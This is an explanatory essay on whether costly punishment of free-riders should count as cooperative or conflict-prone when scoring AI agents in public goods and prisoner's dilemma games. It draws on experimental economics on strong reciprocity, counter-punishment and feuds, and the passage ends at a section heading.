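# Does punishing defectors count as cooperativeness or conflict-proneness? The sign of punishment in scores of AI agents

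## What punishing a defector means, and why a score must give it a sign

Costly punishment means paying some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's payoff. In laboratory cooperation games, people will spend real money to fine a stranger who contributed nothing but took a share of the proceeds. Researchers now run AI agents (programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal) through the same games, and some summarise the agents' behaviour as a cooperativeness score. It is hard to say whether a fine should raise or lower that score.

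Suppose four AI agents share a project. Each has a budget of 20 tokens, and whatever goes into the project benefits all four equally. Agent A contributes 20 tokens, B contributes 18, C contributes 12, and D contributes nothing but receives the same benefit as the others. A does not respond to this. B spends another five tokens to fine D 15 tokens. Which agent is more cooperative, A or B?

Going by contributions, A is narrowly ahead. Someone who expects D to start contributing after the fine would probably pick B, since B paid for an improvement that A and C will enjoy for free. Someone who looks at the 20 tokens the fine destroyed, and wonders what D will do next, might be more confident in picking A.

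*Cooperativeness* is a disposition to act so that all parties can gain, even where acting selfishly would pay more. *Conflict-proneness* is a disposition to start, escalate or prolong interactions in which parties harm one another. Fining D could count as both, because B gave up tokens in a way that might leave the whole group better off, but also harmed D on purpose.

### The two games

In a social dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off if they all act that way. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, gave language models the classic payoffs. Both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector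 gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points against either move (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), but if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would also leave them worse off than cooperating, with an average of 2.5 each.

When the game is repeated, a player can answer a defection in the next round. Singh and colleagues ran some matches for 50 rounds. Others had a 5 percent chance of ending after each turn, so players could not know which round was the last and defect in it safely. The most famous strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

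The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the usual version, four players get 20 tokens each and simultaneously decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whether or not they contributed, so it yields 1.6 tokens for the group but leaves its giver 0.6 tokens worse off. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone gives everything and 20 if nobody gives anything. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends up with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each. A player who takes the benefits of others' cooperation and contributes little or nothing is called a *defector* or *free-rider*.

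After the players have seen one another's contributions, a punishment stage follows. Each player may assign points to any of the others, and each point costs the punisher one token and the target three. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) used these numbers with language-model agents over ten rounds. Versions for human players often cap the points at ten per target and hide who assigned them. One player's payoff for the round is

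$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,G - a_i - 3r_i$$

where $g_i$ is the player's own contribution, $G$ is the whole pot, $a_i$ is the number of points the player assigned and $r_i$ the number received. Adding up the four payoffs gives *group welfare*, the sum of what all players have left after the costs of punishing and being punished:

$$W = 80 + 0.6\,G - 4P$$

with $P$ the total number of points assigned by anybody. Every token in the pot adds 0.6 to the group's total, and every punishment point takes away 4.

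The four agents described at the start played one round of this game. Their pot held 50 tokens, so each drew 20 from it.

| Agent | Contribution | Payoff before punishment | Points assigned | Points received | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 18 | 22 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| C | 12 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| D | 0 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

Group welfare falls from 110 to 90. B ends up last, and D is still ahead of both A and B after paying the fine. The fine is nonetheless large enough to change D's calculation. By giving nothing instead of 20, D gained 12 tokens, and the fine took 15. If D expects the same treatment every time, contributing pays better. (Four points would have left D exactly even.)

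### Withholding is a different thing from fining

Tit-for-tat answers defection by *withholding*, meaning that it stops cooperating but does not give up any of its own payoff to fine the defector. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, withholding does not lower the player's payoff, since defection is the selfish move anyway.

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no costly punishment. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) adds it as a third move. In one version of the game, cooperating costs 1 unit and gives the other player 2, defecting takes 1 unit from the other player, and punishing costs 1 unit and removes 4 from the other player. If the opponent defects, a player who cooperates ends the round at −2 and the defector at 3. If the player defects too, both end at 0. If the player punishes, the punisher ends at −2 and the defector at −3. In that round, punishing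 a defector leaves a player with the same payoff as cooperating with one, and the punisher gains nothing except the defector's loss.

The comparison changes in a group, because a player cannot withhold contributions from the defector alone. If B had reacted to D by contributing nothing in the next round, B would have ended up with 10.8 more tokens than by contributing 18 again, and A, C and D would each have lost 7.2. A, who gave everything, would have lost as much as D, whereas a fine would have been deducted only from D.

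The literature uses "punish" loosely. Singh and colleagues, like many other authors, describe tit-for-tat and its relatives as strategies for punishing an opponent who defects. In a game with only two moves, an agent can punish only by withholding cooperation, which is also its only defence. *Exploitability* is how much others can gain by defecting against an agent. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) measures it in the prisoner's dilemma as the share of rounds in which a language model cooperates with an opponent that always defects. On this measure, a model can become less exploitable only by withholding cooperation in more rounds.

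### Who gets the fine, and why

Fines also differ by target. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, called the sanctioning of people who behave prosocially *antisocial punishment*. In the public goods game, this means costly punishment of players who contributed as much as the punisher or more. B, who gave 18, could therefore fine C, who gave 12, without being antisocial, but not A. Any fine by D, who gave nothing, would be antisocial. If D fined B back, that would also be *counter-punishment*, which is punishment in reply to being punished. A chain of punishment and counter-punishment is a *feud*.

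A count of punishment points alone misses all of this. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) lists separate player traits for how often and how heavily a player punishes, how far the punishment concentrates on low contributors, and whether it goes to players who gave more or less.

The size of a punishment and the motive for it also matter. *Punitiveness* is a tendency to impose punishments larger than the wrong or its deterrence calls for. Five points were enough to leave D worse off for free-riding, so ten points, which would take 30 tokens from D, would start to look punitive. *Spite* is a preference for others being worse off, for its own sake. A spiteful agent might impose the same five-point fine as B did, and one round would not be enough to tell the two agents apart.

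### What an agent does and what it tends to do

A cooperativeness score is supposed to describe what an agent tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) call these "propensities" and "capabilities" in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. An agent may be able to work out that five points will deter D and still never assign any, while another may assign points whenever it has the option, without understanding what they achieve.

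Behaviour in a game is sometimes poor evidence of a disposition. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, point out that a person who would gladly match others' contributions may give nothing because they expect others to give little, and that a person who gives under threat of punishment may do so only out of fear. So if D contributes 20 tokens in the next round, D may be no more cooperative than before.

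The same goes for B's fine. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* gives each agent the sole objective of maximising its own score over all rounds, so B could fine D in round one to earn more later. If D switches from 0 to 20, B gains 8 tokens a round and recovers the five it spent on the fine within one round. B can't recover the tokens it spends on a fine in round ten, so that fine is better evidence that the agent is disposed to punish (or that it has misunderstood the game). Weber and colleagues avoided the problem by having people play a one-shot game, where punishing brings no later material gain.

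### Enforcement or aggression

On one view, B is the better cooperator. A and C may stop paying into the project if D keeps free-riding, so somebody has to make free-riding unprofitable. Whoever does so bears a cost that the others escape, which is why Weber and colleagues treat punishing defectors as arguably a "second-order" form of cooperation. Theorists of *strong reciprocity*, a disposition to cooperate with cooperators and to punish defectors at a cost even with no later personal gain, see this punishment as the enforcement that sustains cooperation. The group can also gain overall. If D gives 20 from now on and never needs another fine, group welfare rises by 12 tokens a round, and by the second such round the group has recovered the 20 tokens that B's fine destroyed.

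Dreber and colleagues take the opposite position, writing that costly punishment "serves to escalate conflicts, not to moderate them". They suggest it may have evolved for coercing others and establishing dominance. On this view, B has hurt another player and made the group poorer when it had the option of withholding, and D now has a reason to hurt B. If D answers with five points of its own, the exchange has cost the group 40 tokens, half of what the four agents started with, and B may well respond in turn. Even if D gives in and pays, on this view it has submitted to B, which is different from cooperating.

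The disagreement is mostly about what happens after the fine, so a bystander who sees only one round can't settle it. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, names punitiveness in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* as a propensity that can enhance cooperation or contribute to conflict, depending on the context.

### Plus, minus or zero

Giving A and B a single score each still requires choosing how to count punishment. A total score adds up several measures, and the *sign* of each measure is plus if it raises the total, minus if it lowers it, and zero if it is left out. Counting the punishment of defectors as a large enough plus puts B ahead of A, while counting it as a minus widens A's lead.

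If punishment gets a weight of zero, only the contributions count, and A beats B by 20 tokens to 18. A negative weight produces the same order. So a designer who leaves punishment out because the question is contested has, in this case, ranked the two agents the same way as someone who sees fines as aggression.

Withholding cooperation is enough to raise the problem. *Eigenmorality*, a 2014 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes two ratings for players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which he devised with his student Tyler Singer-Clark. Both ratings start from how often each player cooperated with each of the others, and both give more credit for cooperating with players who themselves rate highly. (This is circular, so one repeats the calculation until the ratings settle.) The ratings differ in how they count constant defection. "Eigenjesus" counts it as 0, so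 refusing to cooperate with a bad player never earns anything. "Eigenmoses" counts it as −1, so a player who defects on everyone ends up with a negative rating, and defecting against that player adds credit because it multiplies two negative numbers.

*Calculate Morality Metrics*, a documentation page for the Axelrod software library, which simulates such tournaments, reports results for four strategies. One always cooperates, one always defects, one plays tit-for-tat, and one, the grudger, cooperates until its opponent defects and never cooperates again. By plain cooperation rate, the constant cooperator leads with 1.0, and tit-for-tat and the grudger get 0.67 each because both withheld cooperation from the defector. On eigenjesus, these three tie at 0.58. On eigenmoses, tit-for-tat and the grudger lead with 0.60, and the constant cooperator drops to 0.37. The rankings differ even though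 all three metrics rate the same moves. Aaronson writes that the choice among such ratings "is itself a moral judgment".

A score can also give punishment a sign that nobody chose. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests of how language-model agents behave towards one another, has a library of indicators. Each task uses some of them and gives each a direction and a weight. The rate of defection typically counts against the agent. Retaliation, the probability of defecting after the other player has defected, is a separate indicator. Even if retaliation has a weight of zero, punishing by withholding cooperation still lowers the agent's total, because each withheld move counts as a defection.

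Fines can enter a score in the same way. A score that uses group welfare falls by four tokens for every punishment point, whoever receives it, even if its designer never thought about punishment. A score that instead credits an agent with what the others contribute in later rounds gives B a plus if the fine gets D to contribute, and a minus if it frightens A and C into contributing less.

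## How punishment can sustain cooperation

The case for scoring punishment as cooperative begins with groups that have no way to punish. In a public goods game without fines, people usually start by giving 40 to 60 percent of their tokens, then give less as the rounds go on. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 such experiments, in which 73 percent of the 1,042 players gave nothing in the final round. Strong-reciprocity theorists think many of these players were willing to cooperate but had no good way to deal with those who weren't.

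The economist Herbert Gintis proposed the first model of strong reciprocity in 2000. *The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) divides the disposition into rewarding people who cooperate and punishing people who break a norm. Strong reciprocators do this without any later personal gain, unlike reciprocal altruists, who return favours and injuries only when it serves their long-term interest.

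### Why contributions decay

Fehr and Fischbacher attribute the decline to a mix of player types. Many players are *conditional cooperators*, who give more when they expect others to give more, and some players give nothing whatever they expect. The average player therefore gives somewhat less than they expect from the others, so giving falls over time. If people expect the others to give 16 of their 20 tokens, the average player gives 10. People then lower their expectations to 10, and the average player gives about six. Giving stops falling when people give as little as they expect others to give.

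Contributions can collapse without anyone becoming more selfish. When there are no fines, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free-rider only by withholding contributions, which leads other cooperators to withhold theirs. Fehr and Fischbacher cite a theoretical result that a small minority of selfish players can make zero contributions the only equilibrium (the only outcome in which no player would gain by changing their own choice), even if a clear majority are strong reciprocators. So a group in which nobody contributes may still be mostly people who would like to cooperate.

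Fines change the result because players can direct them at particular individuals. According to the same theory, when players can punish one another directly, even a minority of strong reciprocators can make a selfish majority contribute. Conditional cooperators then see high contributions from everyone and keep giving without being threatened.

### How large a fine has to be

D gained 12 tokens by giving nothing. Four punishment points would have cancelled that gain, and the fifth, from B, turned it into a loss. The same calculation applies to anyone who gives nothing in the standard game, whatever the others give. Smaller shortfalls take fewer points to cancel, so one point is enough for someone who gives 15 instead of 20 and gains three tokens (0.6 for each token withheld).

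This assumes that the fine is certain. If the free-rider expects to escape it half the time, cancelling the gain takes eight points.

The number of people who share the punishing also matters. A free-rider in a group of four faces three possible punishers, who choose at the same time and may not be able to consult one another. The table shows how much a player gains or loses by contributing nothing instead of everything.

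| Players who punish | 1 point each | 2 points each | 5 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | +9 | +6 | −3 |
| Two | +6 | 0 | −18 |
| Three | +3 | −6 | −33 |

Two points from each of the three punishers are enough to make free-riding unprofitable, but one point each is not. Punishing together costs each of them two tokens, compared with five for a lone punisher. But if one of the three drops out, the free-rider breaks even. And if each assigns the five points needed to punish alone, the free-rider loses 45 tokens, more than the 44 a free-rider earns when everyone else contributes everything.

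The threat also has to be credible. A purely selfish player would never pay to fine someone in the last round, because it would get nothing back. If all players are selfish and know that the others are, nobody fears a fine in the last round, so nobody contributes. Nobody then has a reason to pay for fines in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fehr and Gächter therefore predict that such players would neither fine nor contribute in any round. Fines can deter free-riding only if some players are willing to punish at a loss and potential free-riders suspect that they are.

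### What happened when Fehr and Gächter allowed fines

Fehr and Gächter tested the prediction on 112 students in Zurich, who played in groups of four with the usual 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. Everyone played ten rounds with fines and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. Forty of the students ("partners") kept the same group throughout, and the other 72 ("strangers") were randomly regrouped every round. The experimenters shuffled the contributions on screen, so even partners could not track a particular player from one round to the next.

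Unlike in the standard game, each point of a fine took away 10 percent of what the target had earned that round, and the punisher's cost rose from one token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* treats this as roughly equivalent to the one-to-three cost ratio in later experiments.

| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without fines | With fines |
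|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with fines, 82.5 percent of the partners gave all 20 tokens, while 53 percent of the same people gave nothing in the last round without fines. One group of four went from all giving zero to all giving 20. Contributions also jumped in the first round in which fines were possible, before anyone could have been fined, and dropped as soon as the experimenters removed the option. So part of the increase came from the threat of fines alone.

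The fines went mainly to low contributors. A partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, while people who gave more than the average received few, and the size of their surplus made no significant difference. (Some high contributors did get fined, and a questionnaire suggested reasons that ranged from error to revenge.)

These fines were larger than deterrence required. Suppose three partners give 18 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing. The fourth earns 41.6 tokens, 10.8 more than by also giving 18, and three punishment points would more than cancel that gain. At 6.8 points, the free-rider loses about 28 tokens. That total could be called punitive, but it averages only a little over two points from each of the other three, none of whom knew what the others would do.

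Among strangers the incentive was much weaker. Each token by which a player fell short of the others' average drew about 0.24 more punishment points. If the others gave 12 tokens each, the player lost between 0.66 and 0.84 tokens for each token withheld, only slightly more than the 0.6 gained by withholding it. Giving more than the average did not significantly reduce punishment any further. A selfish stranger therefore had a reason to give the average but no more, which may partly explain why strangers never settled on a common standard. In their last round with fines, the most common contribution was 15 tokens, which only 14 percent of players chose.

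Fehr and Gächter also looked at what people did after a fine. Among partners who had given less than everything and were fined, 89 percent gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. Among strangers it was 78 percent, by 3.8 tokens. The 2019 review *Punishment: one tool, many uses* points out that such figures don't rule out conditional cooperation: a low contributor who sees that the others gave more may raise their own contribution without any fine. This mainly weakens the claim that a particular fine changed a particular player's behavior. The overall gap between playing with and without fines is much harder to explain without an effect of punishment, because the experimenters decided when fines were available and the same people behaved so differently in the two conditions.

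### Why it matters that the players were strangers

People who punish a free-rider may recover the money they spent through the free-rider's later contributions if the group stays together. Elster (2005) explains that when people play the same game many times but never against the same opponents, punishers can't profit from the cooperation they induce, although third parties might. For example, if B fines D and D then gives more in the next group, D's new partners gain and B does not. This is why Fehr and Gächter call the punishment "altruistic".

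Random matching in the strangers sessions could still bring two players together again, so Fehr and Gächter (1999), a longer version of the same paper, reports two further sessions in which no player met another twice. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary strangers sessions. High contributors did the vast majority of the punishing, and people still punished in the final round.

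Their second well-known experiment, published in 2002, again had people play with changing partners. Cooperation flourished when players could fine one another and broke down when they couldn't. However, Roberts (2013) notes in *When Punishment Pays* that the fines left both individuals and groups poorer.

Other experiments remove further selfish reasons to punish. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes one in which players learned of punishments only after the last round, so punishing could not change anyone's behaviour during the game. Players still punished about as much as usual. Fehr and Fischbacher report a game with a third party who has no stake in the outcome. One player divides 100 units with another who has nothing, and the third party can spend some of their own 50 units to take three times as much from the first player. When the first player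 gave away less than half, 55 percent of third parties paid to punish.

"Altruistic" here describes only the effects of the act, which costs the punisher something and benefits others. The punisher need not feel kindly towards anyone, so an angry person who fines a free-rider still counts as an altruistic punisher if the fine helps strangers. In the longer version of their paper, Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people to imagine that they had given 16 francs, two others had given 14 and 18, and a fourth had given two, and that they then ran into the fourth. Their median anger was 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. When the others had given only three to seven francs, the median was 4.

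Roberts explains fines among strangers differently. People may have evolved to find punishing rewarding because it benefited the punisher on average in groups that stayed together, and the feeling persists even when an experimenter announces that everyone will meet only once. If so, the laboratory results would still stand, but the disposition behind them would have evolved because it served self-interest.

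### Who pays for the enforcement

Suppose B's fine works and D, the free-rider in the four-agent example, starts giving 20 tokens a round. A, B and C then each gain eight tokens a round, but only B has paid for the fine. A and C are *second-order free-riders*, who contribute to the pot but leave punishing to somebody else. If contributing without punishing always earns more than doing both, punishers should gradually disappear, either because they leave fewer descendants or because people copy whoever does better. Free-riding should then return.

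In a 2003 model by Robert Boyd, Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson, competition between groups sustains punishment. The model relies on a difference between failing to contribute and failing to punish. In the standard game, someone who gives everything earns 20 tokens a round less than a full free-rider in the same group, however much the others give, because both draw the same amount from the pot and the free-rider has kept 20 tokens. Punishing costs tokens only when there is someone to punish. If a free-rider turns up in one round out of 20 and imposing a fine costs five tokens, a punisher earns on average only a quarter of a token per round less than a contributor who never punishes. The advantage of belonging to a group that keeps cooperating can outweigh such a small loss. Roberts objects that models of this kind explain how punishment survives once defectors are rare, but not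 how it starts when they are everywhere and a punisher has to pay in every round.

Roberts's own answer is that punishing often pays for itself. One punishment point costs the punisher one token and cancels the target's gain from withholding five. If the target responds by putting five more tokens in the pot, each member of the group receives two, so the punisher ends up one token ahead. A player would do better still if somebody else did the punishing, but one who expects nobody else to do it should punish out of self-interest. Punishers and non-punishers therefore settle into a stable mixture. Roberts's formula gives two-thirds punishers for one set of experimental values, and one half for the standard game, if a single punisher is enough to reform a free-rider. This reasoning applies only when the punisher meets the target again, so it doesn't directly explain the fines that strangers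 impose.

A reputation for punishing might also make up for what the punisher loses by punishing. Fehr and Fischbacher tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split ten units and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who rejects a low offer therefore gives up their own share to punish the proposer. When future proposers could see a responder's record, the smallest offer that responders would accept rose from about three units to more than four. Responders evidently understood that being known as tough would bring them better offers. However, Konishi, Oe and colleagues (2017) note in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* that a lone punisher may come across as less likeable.

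Coordination would lower both that risk and the burden of punishing. In a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, group members first find out how many of them are willing to punish, and they punish only if enough are. Konishi and colleagues think that moral outrage helps people coordinate punishment. They gave 102 students descriptions of norm violations, sometimes adding that most earlier participants had thought the act extremely bad. Learning this made the students angrier and more willing to impose a fine, even though the experimenter had told them not to conform.

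Roberts argues that the coordination argument is logically flawed because, if everyone can agree to punish, everyone could have agreed to cooperate in the first place. That seems too quick, since an agreement to punish is much easier to keep. Someone who breaks an agreement to contribute keeps 12 extra tokens, while someone who breaks an agreement to assign two points saves only two. A more practical difficulty is that people can misjudge who defected. In *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (2017), players sometimes had wrong information about one another's choices, and requiring agreement before a punishment took effect did not raise cooperation.

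Paying punishers would be the simplest remedy, but it made punishment worse at supporting cooperation in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025). The study began with 950 people in a game where one player could keep $20 or split it with another. In some conditions a third player could take money from the first, and in some of those the third player earned a bonus for doing so. One plausible reason for the result is that when a punisher profits from a fine, the target learns little from it about whether they did anything wrong.

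### The cooperator who never punishes

On the strong-reciprocity view, A, who gave all 20 tokens and ignored D, was less cooperative than B. Contributing benefits the group at the contributor's expense, but so does paying for a fine that gets a free-rider to contribute, especially among strangers, where the punisher never recovers the cost. A contributed but didn't punish. Carpenter and colleagues (2009) reserve the name "strong reciprocator" for people who do both. In Bowles and Gintis's 2004 model, people who contribute but never punish are a separate type, and they do better than strong reciprocators because they benefit from the reciprocators' enforcement without doing any of it.

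But this ranking holds only if the fine goes to a low contributor and is needed. A player who expects a fine for cooperating has even less reason to cooperate. And if B and C had already assigned five points to D between them, another five from A would only have destroyed 20 more tokens, so holding back may be more considerate in a group that already has enough punishers. A's inaction counts against A only because D was getting away with free-riding, or would have been if B hadn't stepped in.

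In a group without defectors, a strong reciprocator also behaves the same way as a cooperator who would never punish anyone, so an observer can't tell them apart. In pilot sessions for *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), groups of five contributed a lot and rarely punished, because most of them contained no defector. The experimenters switched to groups of ten, which nearly always had some.

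### Punishment outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that these experiments show less than strong-reciprocity theorists think. They show that people will pay to punish free-riders when an experimenter gives them a cheap and anonymous way to do it, but not that costly punishment by individuals sustains cooperation in real communities, where observers rarely see it. According to Konishi and colleagues, field research suggests that people do punish, but tend to keep the cost down by coordinating.

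How soon punishment repays the punisher depends heavily on the price set in the laboratory. If each token spent takes three from the target, deterring a full free-rider in the standard game costs four tokens, and the punisher gets eight back once the free-rider contributes everything for one round. Roberts observes that experimenters rarely justify this price, and that between equals who can hit back, punishment may cost the punisher about as much as the target. At one token for one, deterrence costs 12 tokens, and the punisher needs a second round of full contributions to come out ahead.

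Defenders reply that an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. Simon Gächter, in a chapter on social order, writes that punishment can ideally work "as a mere threat without being executed much". Fehr and Gächter's partners behaved this way, punishing much more in the early rounds than later, once contributions had risen. Critics answer that the theory then can't be proved wrong, since its defenders would count both frequent and rare punishment in its favour. That is a fair complaint about field observations alone, but an experimenter can test the theory by removing the threat, which is much harder to do in a village. When the threat was removed in Zurich, contributions fell at once.

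Konishi and colleagues asked 687 people in Japan about a recent time they saw someone do something immoral. Many of those who intervened did things like calling the police, which is hardly costly punishment, and they rated restoring fairness as a more important motive than punishing the offender.

Defenders also point to communities without a state. Among the Turkana, pastoralists in East Africa, men may beat a member of their own age group for cowardice in combat, after the community has discussed the case. The Walbiri of Australia appoint one person to carry out a punishment and others to protect that person from retaliation. Critics question whether the punishers in such cases lose anything by punishing, and the cases look more like coordinated enforcement than like one player deciding alone to fine another. But the Walbiri's use of protectors suggests that punishing was risky, and among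 the Aranda, another Australian people, the family of the person punished might kill the punisher in return.

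## How punishment turns into feuds and losses

Walbiri punishers needed protectors because their targets might hit back, and that risk changes what a fine costs a group. Even without retaliation, a fine at first leaves the group poorer. In the standard game, cancelling the gain of a player who contributes nothing takes four punishment points, which cost the punisher four tokens and the target 12, a total loss of 16. Each round in which the target then contributes 20 tokens instead of none adds 12 tokens to the group's total, so the group comes out ahead after two such rounds.

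Each punishment point destroys four tokens, so one round of full contributions from a reformed free-rider makes up for the loss from three points. The table applies this to an exchange in which every fine is four points and the free-rider contributes everything afterwards.

| How far the exchange goes | Tokens destroyed | Rounds of full contributions needed to recover them |
|---|---|---|
| The punisher fines the free-rider | 16 | 2 |
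| The free-rider strikes back once | 32 | 3 |
| The punisher answers that | 48 | 4 |
| The free-rider strikes back again | 64 | 6 |

Many free-riders reform only partly. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, partners who paid a fine raised their next contribution by 4.6 tokens on average. That adds less than three tokens a round to the group's total, so the group needs six rounds to recover the first 16 tokens it lost. If the free-rider never reforms and the punisher keeps fining them, the group loses 16 tokens every round. Over ten rounds it loses 160 tokens, as much as all four players receive in two rounds. The loss doubles if the free-rider retaliates against every fine.

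Retaliation also leaves the punisher worse off. If D doesn't retaliate, B recovers the cost of the fine within one round of full contributions by D. If D retaliates with four points, B is down 16 tokens and needs two such rounds to recover.

### Why targets strike back

Striking back costs D four tokens and recovers none of the 12 that D has just lost. It can still serve D's own interests if the group stays together. If it scares B out of ever punishing again, D can go on free-riding and earn 12 tokens a round more than by contributing. This is Roberts's argument for why punishing benefits the punisher, applied to the free-rider who strikes back.

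People also retaliate when they can't gain from it. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) added a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's design, in which players who had been fined could fine the punisher back. In the strangers sessions, retaliating could not deter later fines, but players still answered a quarter of the 136 fines. A little over half of these replies matched the original fine in points, and 13 percent exceeded it.

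Anger seems to explain much of this counter-punishment. Kamei and Tabero (2025) looked for its motives in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*. Teams of three students made each decision together after a minute of online chat, and two coders read the chat logs for reasons. The motive that predicted counter-punishment was emotional. Having a good reason to fine someone did not reduce retaliation by a statistically significant amount. Players who had fined a below-average contributor lost about 1.9 points to counter-punishment on average, and players who had fined somebody else lost about 2.6. Because most fines went to low contributors, most of the revenge fell on people who were enforcing cooperation.

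Bystanders sometimes side with the target. In a public goods experiment with several punishment stages, Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) found that retaliation dominated the later stages, and that bystanders also favoured retaliation when a punishment was harsh. So an enforcer who punishes too harshly may face more than one opponent.

### Enforcers who keep quiet

The threat of revenge can undermine cooperation before anyone retaliates. In Nikiforakis (2008), *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders once free-riders could hit back. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. The 2004 version, which had a smaller sample, gives a rough size for the effect among strangers. In the last round, players gave 1.8 tokens on average without fines and 3.1 tokens when both fines and retaliation were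 possible. In a control session, players gave 9.25 tokens when their targets could not retaliate.

Enforcers may be right to hold back even when punishment seems worth its expected cost. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that D answers a four-point fine with four points. B's expected cost then rises from four tokens to seven, still less than the eight that B gains from a single round of full contributions by D. The real risk may be higher, because the one-in-four rate covers only the fines that people dared to impose, and the people most likely to retaliate may never have been fined. Among strangers, B gains nothing from D's reform, so the risk of retaliation only adds to B's expected loss.

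The threat of feuds can harm a group even when no feuds occur, so counting feuds would miss the harm. Nikiforakis and Engelmann, in *Feuds in the Laboratory?*, let punishment continue for as many stages as the players kept it going, and found that participants mostly chose strategies that avoided feuds. Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, summarise the effects of this caution when players could recognise one another from round to round. Players became much less willing to punish free-riders, and both contributions and earnings declined.

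The threat of retaliation can reduce punishment without making others more selfish, though. Andrighetto and colleagues also describe a one-shot game in which one player could take money from another, and a third player could then fine the taker. Third players fined much less when the taker could retaliate, yet takers behaved no more selfishly than when they could not.

### When players disagree about who defected

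In the experiments so far, everyone received the same return from the pot, so it was fairly obvious what a fair contribution was. In *Normative conflicts and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) gave group members different benefits from the public good. Punishment was much more likely to trigger counter-punishment and start a feud than in groups with equal benefits. The possibility of a feud sustained cooperation, but the cost of feuding cancelled the whole gain.

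Players can fine each other in good faith when they disagree about what is fair. Suppose the standard game is changed so that two players get 0.5 tokens for every token in the pot and the other two get 0.3, which still yields 1.6 for the group. If all four give 20 tokens, the favoured players end up with 40 each and the others with 24. If the favoured players give 20 each and the others give nine, all four end up with between 28 and 29. Someone who believes in equal contributions will think a player who gives nine tokens is shirking and deserves a fine, while someone who believes in equal earnings will think that player has given a fair share and see the fine as an attack.

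In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl surveyed people with no stake in a public good game. Respondents had well-defined but conflicting views of a fair contribution, based on efficiency, equality or equity. Asking an impartial outsider would therefore not always settle who started a feud.

### How a feud runs

Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012) designed the experiment in *I Dare You to Punish Me* to let feuds develop. In groups of four, 96 students each decided whether to put one euro into a pot that paid the standard return. They then had five rounds in which they could punish each other at the standard price. Players went by the names of moons, and everyone could see who had fined whom and by how much. The students did this three times, with new groupmates each time.

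The researchers counted a vendetta whenever one player punished another, the target retaliated, and the original punisher punished again. They found 71 vendettas, about one each time a group played. These lasted an average of 3.9 rounds out of a possible five, and 46 percent ended only because the rounds ran out. Larger fines drew larger retaliation. A few players, perhaps guessing which round would be the last, waited until then to take revenge so that nobody could retaliate.

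Whether a feud followed depended heavily on who had fined whom in the opening punishment round. When a contributor fined a non-contributor, no feud followed in 77 percent of the 106 cases. Other opening fines, including those by non-contributors against contributors (26 cases) and those between players who had made the same choice (42 cases), led to a feud about half the time. However, fines by contributors against non-contributors were so much more common that, on these figures, they still led to roughly 24 feuds, compared with about 34 from all the others.

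This looks at odds with Kamei and Tabero, whose targets retaliated about equally hard against everyone, but the two experiments measure different things. Kamei and Tabero allowed only one reply, whereas Fehl and colleagues' count requires the punisher to punish again after the target retaliates. Fehl and colleagues' players also made an all-or-nothing choice, so it was clear who had failed to contribute. In a game with contributions from 0 to 20, a player who gave 9 may feel wronged by a fine from one who gave 12.

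Students who stayed out of vendettas earned 17.05 euros on average, and those involved in at least one earned 10.44. Some of the peaceful players may never have been fined, so the gap may overstate what self-restraint would have saved. The share of players who contributed still rose, from 48 percent the first time to 72 percent the third. Fehl and colleagues attribute the rise to the opening punishment round, when fines went mostly to non-contributors. They had no comparison group without fines, so it is hard to say how much of the rise punishment caused.

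### Why withholding beat fining in pairs

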